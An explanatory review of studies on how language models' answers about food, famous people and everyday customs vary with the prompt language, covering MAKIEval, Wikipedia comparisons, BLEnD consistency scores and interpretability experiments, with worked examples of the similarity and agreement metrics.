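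Gaps and errors in Wikidata might lower the scores for some languages. Conia and colleagues found many wrong names in Chinese, and the two forms of Chinese have the lowest average overlap with other languages, at 0.17 and 0.15. But Conia and colleagues also found that most little-read entries lack Japanese names, and Japanese has one of the highest average overlaps, at 0.20. This comparison is only suggestive, because popular dishes are more likely to have names in every language.

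The amount of training text is a weaker explanation. If it were decisive, English would overlap most with the other languages, but it averages 0.19, behind German at 0.21 and Arabic and Japanese at 0.20. Chinese, which also has an enormous amount of text on the web, comes last. This may be because its templates asked for shorter scenes, which probably mention fewer foods, and a shorter list caps the score.

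Neither region nor any single alternative explains the whole map. The hypothesis would be easier to judge if Zhao and colleagues had reported scores separately for each country in the prompts. German and Italian texts might agree about dinner in Germany and Italy because both languages have plenty of text about those places. If they also agreed unusually well about dinner in Thailand, that would be better evidence of a shared European view of the rest of the world.

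### The same comparison in Wikipedia

The hypothesis also implies that the regional pattern exists in what people write, before any model learns from it. Researchers have looked for such patterns in Wikipedia, where volunteers write each language edition largely separately.

*Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia* (2015) examined 31 European food cultures. It compared how language communities described their own and others' cuisines, and how much interest they took in them. To check that the resulting links between communities were meaningful, it used migration statistics and the European Social Survey, a survey of beliefs and values in many countries. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review of the field, reports that communities with similar values tended to have similar culinary practices, as did neighbouring countries.

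This supports the idea that regional food cultures leave traces in text. The study covered only Europe, so it can't show that European languages agree more than others. Neighbours also tend to have related languages, similar religions and many migrants in common, any of which could produce the similarity.

*Linguistic neighbourhoods* (2016) compared several of these explanations, using the subjects that editors in each Wikipedia language community worked on as a measure of the community's interests. Bilingualism, similarity between the languages and shared religion best explained the interests that communities had in common. Geographical distance had a significant but much weaker effect. If the same holds for the texts that models learn from, "region" may be mostly a stand-in for related languages and shared religious history. The four European languages in MAKIEval have both. Arabic and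 Persian are unrelated languages but share a religious tradition, and they score 0.24 in the food scenes. Japanese and Korean are harder to explain this way.

Wikipedia also gives some idea of how much two languages overlap when people do the writing. In *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, Hecht and Gergle (2010) tested the "global consensus hypothesis", which holds that every language's encyclopedia should cover roughly the same subjects in nearly the same way. They used the links between 25 editions, with 11 million articles in total, to group articles on the same subject. Bilingual checkers found no wrong matches in a sample from three language pairs, but between 2 and 8 per cent of the articles left unmatched did have a counterpart in the other language.

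More than 74 per cent of subjects had an article in only one language, and 6,966 subjects, or 0.12 per cent, had one in all 25 editions. Even if the 8 per cent rate held for all 25 editions, about 68 per cent of subjects would still have an article in only one language. The English edition was three times as large as the German one but covered about half of the German edition's subjects. The German-only articles included one on Prinzipalmarkt, a shopping district in Münster.

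Hecht and Gergle did not use Jaccard similarity here, but it can be estimated from their coverage figures and article counts. German and French, whose editions were similar in size, score about 0.20. German and English score about 0.14, partly because their difference in size limits the highest possible score to 0.32. These scores are close to MAKIEval's averages only by coincidence, since an encyclopedia also covers subjects such as footballers, villages and chemical compounds.

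Articles on the same subject are a closer parallel to scenes about the same dinner. For a sample of the subjects found in all 25 editions, Hecht and Gergle compared which other subjects the articles linked to. They used the overlap coefficient, which does not penalize short articles, and the average was 0.41. For two equally long lists of links, that corresponds to a Jaccard score of 0.26. On average, the links in two languages' articles on a subject such as Sarah Palin or milk thus overlapped only slightly more than the foods in ChatGPT's scenes.

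Some of the differences were cultural. For example, the Spanish article on psychology had a section about Latin America's contribution to the field, which the German article lacked. Others came from linking habits. Both articles discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it. Hecht and Gergle noted that two people from the same culture, with the same information, might also describe a subject differently.

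Hecht and Gergle left that possibility for future work, but another of their experiments did compare a language with itself. They used a program that estimates how closely two words are related by comparing the Wikipedia articles in which they occur. They ran it on 2,000 word pairs in ten languages, each time with 10,000 random articles from one edition. Excluding pairs of identical words, the estimates from different languages correlated at only 0.18 on average. They then repeated the test with 16 random sets of English articles, and these estimates correlated at 0.42. Language made a clear difference, but most of the shortfall from a correlation of 1 also occurred within English, where only the choice of articles varied. Without a similar comparison for MAKIEval, no one can say how much of the distance between 0.2 and 1 comes from the change of language.

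Hecht and Gergle also objected to treating every difference between editions as a gap to fill. Danish readers would probably have little use for a long passage on psychology in Latin America. Similarly, in the published version of MAKIEval, Zhao and colleagues expect high consensus to be useful for answering factual questions in many languages but think divergence may be better for storytelling or for adapting a text to local readers.

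## Who counts as the greatest: answers about famous people in ten languages

When a model writes everyday scenes about a country in two languages, the two lists of foods, songs or vehicles share roughly a third of their items. Answers to questions about famous people seem to differ much less between languages. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked three models questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" in ten languages, and the same few names dominated the answers in nearly every language.

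The questions combine five adjectives (greatest, most influential, most important, most famous and most impactful) with fifteen professions, from physicist and composer to the vaguer "leader" and "person". The languages are English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and Arabic. Three models answered every question five times in each language, giving 11,250 answers, 750 for each profession. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They were among the leading models of 2024, when the preprint came out, and are far behind today's. The version published in May 2025 reports the same data.

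Like MAKIEval's neutral prompts, the questions don't name a country, so a model is not wrong to answer differently in different languages. Someone who asks in Bengali may well expect to hear about Tagore.

### Three ways to count names

To compare two languages, Goethals and Rhue count how many answers in each language mention each person. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. If person i appears in aᵢ answers in one language and bᵢ in the other, then

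cosine(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The score is 0 when the languages have no names in common and 1 when the counts are in the same proportions.

Suppose a model gives 25 answers about writers in Hindi and 25 in Portuguese. Shakespeare appears in 20 answers in each language, and each language also has five local writers who each appear once. The cosine similarity is (20 × 20) / (20² + 5 × 1²) = 400/405, or 0.99. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.09, because just one of the eleven writers appears in both languages. If each local writer appeared in ten answers instead of one, the cosine would drop to 400/900, or 0.44, and the Jaccard similarity would stay at 0.09.

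The Jaccard score can also be high when the cosine is low. If answers in both languages mention the same two writers, but one language's answers mention the first 20 times and the second once while the other's do the reverse, the Jaccard score is 1 and the cosine is 0.10. The cosine formula multiplies and squares the counts, so frequent names affect the result far more than names that appear once.

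Novelty measures how unusual the names in a set of answers are. If a share p(i) of all answers about a profession mention person i, each mention of that person scores −log₂ p(i), and novelty is the average score over all mentions in the set. A name in every answer scores 0, a name in half of them scores 1, and a name in an eighth scores 3. Alan Turing, who appears in 96.4 per cent of the answers about computer scientists, scores 0.05. A person mentioned in only one of the 750 answers scores 9.6.

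The third measure, the Gini coefficient, is better known as a measure of income inequality. Here it shows how unequally the mentions are spread over the n people named for a profession:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where xᵢ is the number of mentions of person i and μ is the average number per person. It is 0 if everyone gets the same number of mentions and approaches 1 if one person out of many gets them all.

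A high Gini coefficient does not show that answers agree across languages. If all 75 answers about a profession in each of the ten languages named that language's own national hero, along with ten other local people once each, the coefficient would be 0.79 even though no two languages shared a name.

### The superstar effect

Goethals and Rhue call their main finding the superstar effect, a term from research on markets where a few products make up most of the sales and many others each sell a little. For every profession, at least one person appears in more than two-thirds of the answers.

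| Profession | Most frequent name | Share of answers | Distinct names | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | Adam Smith | 96.3% | 85 | 1.32 |
| Philosopher | Plato | 92.7% | 152 | 1.67 |
| Physicist | Einstein | 87.3% | 97 | 1.74 |
| Computer scientist | Alan Turing | 96.4% | 119 | 1.88 |
| Composer | Mozart | 86.5% | 208 | 2.01 |
| Artist | Leonardo da Vinci | 93.2% | 227 | 2.19 |
| Mathematician | Newton | 84.5% | 237 | 2.25 |
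| Medical researcher | Louis Pasteur | 76.1% | 203 | 2.33 |
| Chemist | Marie Curie | 67.9% | 174 | 2.34 |
| Person | Einstein | 74.1% | 266 | 2.36 |
| Leader | Gandhi | 70.0% | 260 | 2.38 |
| Political figure | Gandhi | 71.2% | 333 | 2.38 |
| Military leader | Alexander the Great | 84.8% | 286 | 2.42 |
| Writer | Shakespeare | 87.9% | 365 | 2.89 |
| Poet | Shakespeare and Homer | 75.3% each | 384 | 3.00 |

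These shares are better evidence of agreement between languages than the Gini coefficients, which lie between 0.85 and 0.89 for every profession. Each language supplies 75 of the 750 answers, so a name in more than 500 of them must appear in at least seven languages. Turing is missing from only 27 answers. Even if all 27 were in the same language, he would appear in 64 per cent of that language's answers.

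However, a mention means less than a vote. The average answer names 5.8 people, and each counts equally, whether the model calls that person the greatest or adds the name at the end of a list. Hitler, for example, is mentioned in 30 per cent of the answers about political figures.

Goethals and Rhue expected more agreement in science than in politics and the arts, reasoning that scientific achievements cross borders more easily. The table supports this only in part. Economists, physicists and computer scientists are near the top, but so are philosophers and composers, and chemists score almost the same as political figures. There is clearly less agreement about poets and writers, perhaps because literature, unlike music and visual art, depends on translation. A high novelty score for poets could mean that each language has its own favourites, but it could also mean that answers vary just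 as much from one run to the next within a single language.

Local figures are seldom the most frequent answer, even where the languages disagree. Gandhi is the most frequent political figure in six of the ten languages, Mao Zedong in Chinese and Russian, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Among the four languages where Gandhi does not come first, only Chinese has a local figure in first place. Shakespeare is the most frequent writer in every language, including Russian and Spanish.

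### Which languages agree most

Goethals and Rhue map the cosine scores for each model, placing languages with similar answers close together. On all three maps, the European languages cluster together and the Asian languages lie nearer the edge. The paper does not give the scores, so the maps show which languages are closer but not how much any two agree.

They also compare the scores with a database of vocabulary similarity between languages. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, have many words with similar forms and meanings. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.45 for GPT-4, 0.53 for Claude and 0.40 for Llama. Languages with similar vocabularies tended to produce similar lists of great people, but there were many exceptions.

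The paper gives p-values of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.006 for these correlations. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. The values for GPT-4 and Llama match what the standard test gives for 45 independent observations, one for each pair of the ten languages. (For Claude the same test gives about 0.0002, so the printed value may be a misprint.) But the pairs are not independent, because each language belongs to nine of them. If the Urdu answers are unusual, nine scores fall at once. A sounder test would shuffle the language names thousands of times and count how often the correlation was at least as high. Finding the correlation in all three models is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the models were tested on the same ten languages and the same translations.

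Differences in answer length may also explain the clusters. Cosine similarity stays the same if all the counts for one language double, but it changes if the answers name more people. Suppose a model names only Einstein in each of 25 answers in one language, and Einstein plus the same nine other physicists in each of 25 answers in another. The cosine similarity is 0.32, although the model may rank the physicists identically in both languages.

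Llama named an average of 9.4 people per answer in English and 1.4 in Arabic. Its four highest averages were for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, so answer length alone could place these languages close together on its map. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 averaged between 4.2 and 5.8 names in every language, and its correlation with vocabulary was higher than Llama's.

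GPT-4 used more distinct names in each of the non-European languages (333 to 419) than in each of the five European ones (160 to 204). If the extra names belong to local figures, this is a real cultural difference, but they could also be mistakes.

### Translation and name recognition

Mistakes could enter at several points. GPT-4o translated every question from English and every answer back into English. A program then picked out the personal names, and Goethals and Rhue merged different spellings by hand. MAKIEval matches names to Wikidata, but Goethals and Rhue did not check theirs against a database, so a poet the model invented would count as a novel name.

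The published lists contain some errors. Among the computer scientists, "Tim Berners" appears in 314 answers and "Lee" in 313, because the program split the name Tim Berners-Lee in two. Among the artists, "Charles David" appears in 27 per cent of the answers, probably because the program counted Michelangelo's statue of David as a person.

Errors like these matter little for the comparison if they are equally common in every language, but could bias it either way if they affect some languages more than others. GPT-4o might spell the name of a little-known Bengali poet differently each time, which would lengthen the Bengali tail. Or the program might miss the name, leaving only Shakespeare and Homer, which would make Bengali look more like English. Goethals and Rhue point to earlier research in which such programs recognised Western names better than Arabic ones. They also checked some of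 the answers to make sure translation had not changed the people named.

None of this casts doubt on the result for Turing or Adam Smith, whose names are easy to translate and recognise. The findings about less famous people are less certain, which also makes it less certain which languages have distinctive answers.

As with MAKIEval, a score comparing one language with itself would help. Goethals and Rhue ran every question five times, so they could have compared the runs within each language, but they report no such baseline.

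### Famous everywhere or famous at home

The superstar effect can occur even when there is very little overlap among the less famous names. Ten economists account for about 92 per cent of all mentions of economists, and the other 75 share the rest. A cosine score mostly reflects those ten, whereas a Jaccard score gives most of the weight to the other 75. Mentions of poets are less concentrated, with the ten most frequent names making up about 60 per cent and the other 374 making up the rest.

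Across all professions, the answers contain 2,409 distinct names, but each language uses only 592 of them on average, so the average name appears in about 2.5 of the ten languages. These totals limit the average overlap between two languages to between about 100 and 390 names, which for lists of 592 means a Jaccard score between 0.09 and 0.49. The lower part of that range matches what MAKIEval found for everyday topics.

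No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in *Same question, different history*. They asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, such as the radio and the aeroplane, and analysed 75,896 answers. The most famous claimants, the Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell, Newton and Marconi, appeared in 98 to 100 per cent of the relevant answers, almost regardless of language. But Alexander Popov, whom Russia celebrates as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 per cent of the answers in Russian and 48 per cent of those in other languages. Alberto Santos-Dumont, Brazil's pioneer of flight, appeared in 81 per cent in Portuguese and 66 per cent in other languages.

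Many of the questions named two of the claimants, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", which made answers in every language more likely to mention them. When a question named nobody, asking it in the language associated with a claimant tripled the odds that the answer would mention him. Across all questions, it raised those odds by 80 per cent.

Guey and colleagues had two of the eleven models read the answers in the original languages, rather than translating them back into English, and record which claimants appeared. Neither model assessed its own answers, and the two agreed on 98 per cent of these decisions. The effect persisted among claimants whose names are spelled the same in every language, so poor recognition of foreign scripts does not explain it. But the team chose questions with rival national heroes, which gives language more influence than it would have on a question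 about the greatest physicist.

Language can matter even when the question names a country. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to name role models for 222 nationalities. Political figures made up 38 per cent of the names in English and 45 per cent in Mandarin. For academics, the country may matter more than the language. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models in English, Spanish and German to recommend scholars. They found that the diversity of the names depended mainly on the user's stated location.

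The simplest explanation for the stars is that the training text mentions them more often. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested a version of this with OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. They counted how often people's names occurred in the data and had the models judge which of two people was more popular. For the larger model, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the counts. That figure is partly due to the sample, which consisted of the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names from a set of 5,000. The correlation was 0.60 within the frequent group and only 0.14 within the rare one, so frequency explains the judgments about stars better than those about rarely mentioned people.

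The tail may depend on the text in each language, but the amount written about a person does not seem decisive. When Guey and colleagues controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the prompt language, the effect of language shrank only slightly.

People also write mostly about the same famous people. *The most influential philosophers in Wikipedia* (2025), a ranking based on different language editions, puts Aristotle first and Plato second. The models also named these two most often. The rankings differ further down, with Karl Marx third in Wikipedia but ninth in the models' answers. A survey would be needed to learn whether Hindi or Bengali speakers would put Shakespeare ahead of their own writers, and Goethals and Rhue name a survey as the main next step.

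## The same everyday questions in eight languages, and why the answers change

Resck and colleagues gave the model a nationality and kept it the same while changing the language of the question. This ruled out the explanation that the model was adapting to its likely readers, as it may be when it names different poets in Bengali and Russian. If the answer still changes, as in their example of Shakespeare and Cervantes, the prompt language has overridden the stated nationality. They call this cross-lingual cultural inconsistency. They also asked every question without a nationality to see how much difference stating one makes.

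### Taking the country out of the question

The questions come from the multiple-choice form of BLEnD. For a question about common snacks for preschool children, the options are finger-shaped biscuits from North Korea, jam sandwiches from Algeria, semolina from Assam and toast from Greece. The original question names one of these places, but Resck and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 remove the name. Without it, all four options are reasonable, and the model's choice shows which place's habits it defaults to.

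BLEnD included translations of the questions, and GPT-5.2 translated the answer options. Each of the eight prompt languages is matched with a country: English (the United States), Spanish (Mexico), Chinese (China), Arabic (Algeria), Indonesian (Indonesia), Korean (South Korea), Greek (Greece) and Persian (Iran). The test set has 79 questions, many of which appear several times with different options, making 391 items in each language and 3,128 prompts in all.

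A later model, GPT-5.4, checked 240 of the prompts. It found that the country had not been successfully removed from just under 2 per cent of them, and that 7 per cent had minor faults in the translated options. The researchers reviewed every case it flagged and a small sample of the rest. One faulty option can make the answer in one language differ from those in all seven others, so translation may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

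In the version with a nationality, the prompt describes the model as a person from Mexico, for example, and includes an instruction to answer according to Mexican norms and practices. In the Shakespeare example, the nationality belongs to the user. Giving it to the model makes it even clearer whose habits the answer should reflect.

The three models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion.

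### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of language pairs in which the model chooses the same option. But language models often favour certain positions in a list, which inflates raw agreement. A model that always picks option A scores 100 per cent, whatever the question. One that randomly picks A 90 per cent of the time and B the rest scores 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, on average.

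Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each option is chosen overall. Here the raters are the eight prompt languages.

Resck and colleagues changed how Fleiss's kappa treats invalid answers, such as a reply with no option letter. Leaving these answers out would make a model look more consistent than it is, and putting them all in one category would count two invalid answers as an agreement. Their version, Singleton Fleiss's kappa, puts each invalid answer in its own category, so it never matches another answer.

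For N questions in n languages, let nᵢⱼ be the number of languages that give answer j to question i, and let pⱼ be answer j's share of all the answers. Then

observed agreement: Pₒ = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (N × n × (n − 1))

expected agreement: Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the languages always agree, provided they don't give the same answer to every question, and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

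Suppose a model answers two questions in four languages. Its answers to the first are A, A, A and B, and its answers to the second are B, B, C and something invalid. Each question has six pairs of languages. Three pairs agree on the first question and one on the second, so the observed agreement is 4/12, or 0.333. Of the eight answers, three are A, three are B, one is C and one is invalid, so the agreement expected by chance is (3² + 3² + 1² + 1²)/8², or 0.3125. Kappa is (0.333 − 0.3125)/(1 − 0.3125), or 0.03. A third of the pairs agree, but chance would produce nearly all of that agreement. Leaving out the invalid answer would raise kappa to 0.05.

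For the model that picks A nine times in ten, expected agreement is also 82 per cent, so its kappa is 0. For a model that always picks A, the formula divides zero by zero, and Resck and colleagues set the score to 0.

The correction also matters for real models. When the team showed Llama some sample questions and answers before each item, raw agreement rose from 56 to 63 per cent, but kappa rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. These figures imply that expected agreement rose from about 0.26 to 0.34, because the model concentrated its answers on fewer letters.

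Kappa corrects only for how often each answer letter is chosen. If one snack is the obvious choice in any language, or the model prefers the American option everywhere, the resulting agreement counts in full.

### How consistent the models are

The table gives the kappa scores of the models as their makers released them. The last column is an average over the eight nationalities.

| Model | All eight languages | Higher-resource | Lower-resource | Indo-European | Other languages | All eight, nationality stated |
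|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.309 | 0.461 | 0.271 | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.409 | 0.469 | 0.392 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.424 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.540 | 0.618 |

When asked the same question in two languages, Qwen gives the same answer 48 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and Gemma 69 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent. The answer is the same in all eight languages for 9 per cent of the questions in Qwen, 18 per cent in Llama and 36 per cent in Gemma. The larger models are more consistent, but the three models also come from different companies and have different training data.

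Agreement is much lower when the models have to write their own answers. Resck and colleagues asked the 79 questions again without any options, and kappa fell to 0.07 for Qwen, 0.11 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma. Chance agreement is close to zero for open questions, so these scores are almost the same as raw agreement. They are probably somewhat too low, because a program matched the answers using word lists and counted any match it missed as a disagreement. Even so, most people ask chatbots open questions, and the multiple-choice scores overstate how similar those users would find the answers.

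#### Higher- and lower-resource languages

Resck and colleagues call English, Chinese and Spanish higher-resource, based on their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other five each make up about 1 per cent of the archive or less. All three models are more consistent within the higher-resource group. The difference is 0.19 for Qwen (0.461 against 0.271), but only 0.08 for Llama and 0.06 for Gemma. Resampling the 79 questions gives the group scores a standard deviation of up to 0.04, so the two smaller differences are less certain.

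Qwen's raw agreement rate is 60 per cent between two higher-resource languages, 46 per cent between two lower-resource languages, and 48 per cent between one of each. Its answers in a lower-resource language therefore match those in a higher-resource language such as English about as often as those in another lower-resource language. Similarity between languages is unlikely to explain the 60 per cent rate, since Chinese shares neither a script nor a family with English and Spanish.

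The team also added languages to the comparison one at a time. Consistency fell when they started with the languages with the most text and rose when they started with those with the least. They treat this as an association rather than proof that more text would improve consistency. Languages with little text also differ from the others in script, family, region and translation quality, and eight languages are too few to separate these factors.

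#### Language families

English, Spanish, Greek and Persian are Indo-European languages, while Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Korean each belong to a different family. Llama and Gemma are more consistent within the Indo-European group than within the other four languages, but Qwen is less consistent, with 0.244 for the Indo-European group and 0.355 for the others. Because the other four do not form a family, a fairer test of whether shared ancestry helps is to compare the Indo-European pairs with all other pairs. In raw agreement, the Indo-European pairs are ahead by 4 percentage points in Gemma and 1 point in Llama, and behind by 6 points in Qwen.

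Qwen's low score seems to come mainly from Greek and Persian. On a separate set of 1,056 items that the team used for training, Qwen's answer was invalid or differed from the most common answer 502 times in Greek, 411 times in Persian and 281 times in English. The real differences are probably larger, because the team had already removed items from the set to balance the languages.

#### Stating a nationality

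Giving the model a nationality raises the average kappa by only 0.015 for Qwen and Llama and by 0.037 for Gemma. The effect depends on the nationality. Qwen and Llama are most consistent when given American nationality (0.360 and 0.468), and slightly less consistent with Indonesian nationality than with none.

This small effect helps to explain the disagreement. If the answers differed mainly because the model was adapting to an unknown reader, telling it which country's habits to follow should have removed most of the differences. Qwen chose the stated country's answer 42 per cent of the time, Llama 50 per cent and Gemma 58 per cent, all above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. But a model that follows the instruction about half the time, and not always on the same questions in each language, will still often give different answers in different languages.

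Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to culture. The models always gave their most probable answer, so repeating a prompt would not change the result, but rewording it in the same language might. Resck and colleagues do not report testing this. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) has the closest test. It asked 18 open models to name mythological figures, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions, using five wordings in English and five in the language of the tradition. The average correlation between errors was 0.57 for two wordings in the same language and 0.29 for two in different languages. Rewording alone therefore changed which names the models got wrong, and switching languages changed this considerably more.

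### Where the answer changes inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state, a long list of numbers for each piece of the text, and the model normally computes its answer from only the last layer's state. Resck and colleagues fed each earlier layer's state directly into the final output step to see which option the model would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. BLEnD's records show which country that option came from.

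In Llama, which has 32 layers, the answers shift towards the country of the prompt's language at around layers 22 to 25. For example, Indonesian prompts increasingly lead to the Indonesian option, and Greek prompts to the Greek one. Answers in different languages also begin to agree more with one another at about the same point. Both can happen at once, probably because the earlier layers produce nearly arbitrary answer letters, which match neither the home country's option nor the answers in other languages.

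A country's answers could also become more common in every language at once. To check for this, the team fitted a line to each country's share of the answers across the layers, separately for each prompt language. In Llama, the share grew fastest in the country's own language for seven of the eight countries. The exception was Algeria, whose share grew faster in English and Greek than in Arabic. Qwen and Gemma show a similar but less regular pattern, again in their later layers. In all three models, the answers to Arabic prompts shifted more towards American answers than towards those of any other country.

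Resck and colleagues consider this drift a major cause of the inconsistency. From the first layer to the last, a country gains 4.4 percentage points more in its own language than in the others in Llama, 3.2 points more in Gemma and 1.9 points more in Qwen. The effect is noticeable because each of the eight countries accounts for only about 7 to 11 per cent of Llama's answers. But Llama's answers in any two languages differ 44 per cent of the time, so drift probably explains only part of the disagreement. Qwen also has the weakest drift and the lowest consistency, the opposite of what one would expect if drift were the main cause.

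#### Moving a state from one prompt to another

Reading out the intermediate layers shows when the answer changes but not what changes it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues intervened directly in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025). Their questions each had an American option and a local one, such as whether George or Sergey was a common name "here".

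They first ran the question in Russian and saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Then they ran it in English and replaced the state at the same layer with the saved one. The Russian version labelled its options with letters and the English version with numbers. If the English run gave a letter, the replacement had only carried over the finished Russian answer. If it gave the number for Sergey, the replacement had changed which place the model treated as "here", and the English run had worked out the answer from that.

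Replacing the state at an early layer had little effect, and replacing it at a late layer carried over the answer letter from the saved run. Between layers 23 and 30, the English run often gave the local answer, using the number from its own prompt. So the state at these layers contains information about the culture that helps determine the answer. The effect was stronger when the saved state came from a prompt that named the user's country.

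Language alone was a weak cue. Given two options, the model picked the one that suited the prompt language only 55 to 62 per cent of the time. When the prompt also gave the user's country, the figure was 86 to 91 per cent. Resck and colleagues' results for stated nationalities look less encouraging, but their task was harder. Picking out the Greek snack from four plausible foods takes more knowledge than telling a Russian name from an American one.

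#### Whether different languages use different paths

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model answers the same question in the same way internally when the language changes. They turned 50 BLEnD questions into unfinished statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", and made versions about seven countries in seven languages or varieties. They treated British and American English as separate varieties, and did the same for the Spanish of Spain and Mexico and the Korean of South and North Korea.

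For each version, the researchers traced which internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model contributed to the next word and how strongly those features influenced one another. They compared these paths using weighted Jaccard similarity, which gives strong connections more weight than weak ones.

The overlap between any two of English, Spanish, Korean and Chinese was only 0.01 to 0.03 when the country stayed the same. It averaged 0.28 when the language stayed American English and the country changed. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model's path depends much more on the prompt language than on the culture being asked about.

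The published scores suggest a simpler explanation for part of this, which is the number of words in a country's name. In English, any two of South Korea, North Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, which all have two-word names, have an overlap of at least 0.30. Any two of Spain, Mexico and China, which have one-word names, have an overlap of at least 0.43. Every pair with one country from each group scores between 0.15 and 0.19. These groups make little cultural sense, since they put North Korea with the United States and Spain with China.

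The Korean results look similar. North Korea overlaps with the United States, Britain and China, all of which have two-syllable names in Korean, and hardly at all with South Korea. Cho and colleagues describe the low overlap between the two Koreas as unexplained, but the length of the names may partly explain it. If the method is sensitive to word position, translation would produce a low overlap even if the model drew on the same knowledge in both languages.

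Veselovsky and colleagues found evidence that models use some of the same mechanism across languages to adapt answers to a culture. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for English prompts with and without a stated country. Adding this difference to the model's hidden state while it answered in another language also made those answers more local. The model's processing may therefore depend heavily on the language, even though the step that selects a culture works similarly in all of them.

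### Knowledge that depends on the language

A model may also have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it in some languages. In the mythology study, a simple classifier could identify the right tradition from the model's hidden state 79 per cent of the time on average. The models chose the right name from a list of ten 67 per cent of the time, but produced it unaided in English only 26 per cent of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that most of the loss occurs when the model generates its answer, and that the prompt language affects which names it produces.

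Using the local language may give better access to a model's local knowledge even when the model scores worse in that language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models in English and local languages across 13 places, with questions about local culture and questions unrelated to culture. The unrelated questions measured how well a model handled each language in general. Once the analysis adjusted for this, the local language had an advantage on questions about local culture in nearly every setting. This could explain why the models in BLEnD's original tests answered questions about Ethiopia better in English than in Amharic, because their weak Amharic may have hidden this advantage.

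Two effects could reduce agreement between languages. A Persian prompt may bring up Iranian habits that an English prompt does not, and the model may misread Persian more often than English. Researchers cannot separate these effects using a kappa score alone.

Models' answers differ by language on requests for advice as well as on quiz-like questions. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real conversations with chatbots. None of the requests mentioned a culture. They gave each request to five models ten times in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. They then translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to one of six cultures.

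That model assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original language. It chose from a short list of cultures, so a passing mention of rupees might have been enough for it to label an answer Indian. The result shows that the answers contained recognisable local details, but it doesn't measure how much the advice itself differed.

Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also received consistently lower marks for quality than those in English. The judge was a language model and might have been worse at reading Hindi, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi answers really were worse.

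They also tested whether any small change to a prompt would have an effect similar to changing its language. They gave Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter model, more than 750 questions about the customs of 29 regions. Its accuracy differed significantly across the six languages tested (p ≈ 0.00000001). When they instead added various strings of random characters to the questions, accuracy differed between the strings by no more than chance would produce (p = 0.80).

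When a model's answers change with the language, the change may not reflect the views of the people who speak that language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured what 11 models treated as a neutral political position in 16 languages. This position changed with the language, but the changes did not correlate significantly on any of 11 topics with speakers' answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Sixteen languages are too few to detect a moderate correlation, so the changes may still be related to speakers' views.

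### When the answer should change

Whether a changed answer is a mistake depends on the question and on the information the model has about the user. The boiling point of water at sea level should be the same in every language. If the answer varies by place and the prompt doesn't identify the user's background, the language is a reasonable clue to where the user lives. If the prompt states a nationality or names a country, that should take priority over the language.

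By this standard, the models sometimes adapt too little. Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and the model answered green when the question mentioned Japan. Someone asking in Japanese would probably want that answer even without mentioning Japan.

Resck and colleagues measured the headline kappa scores for the three models without stating a nationality. Some of the changes in the answers may therefore have been appropriate, so the scores are not error rates. The scores with a stated nationality measure failure better, although they are almost the same.

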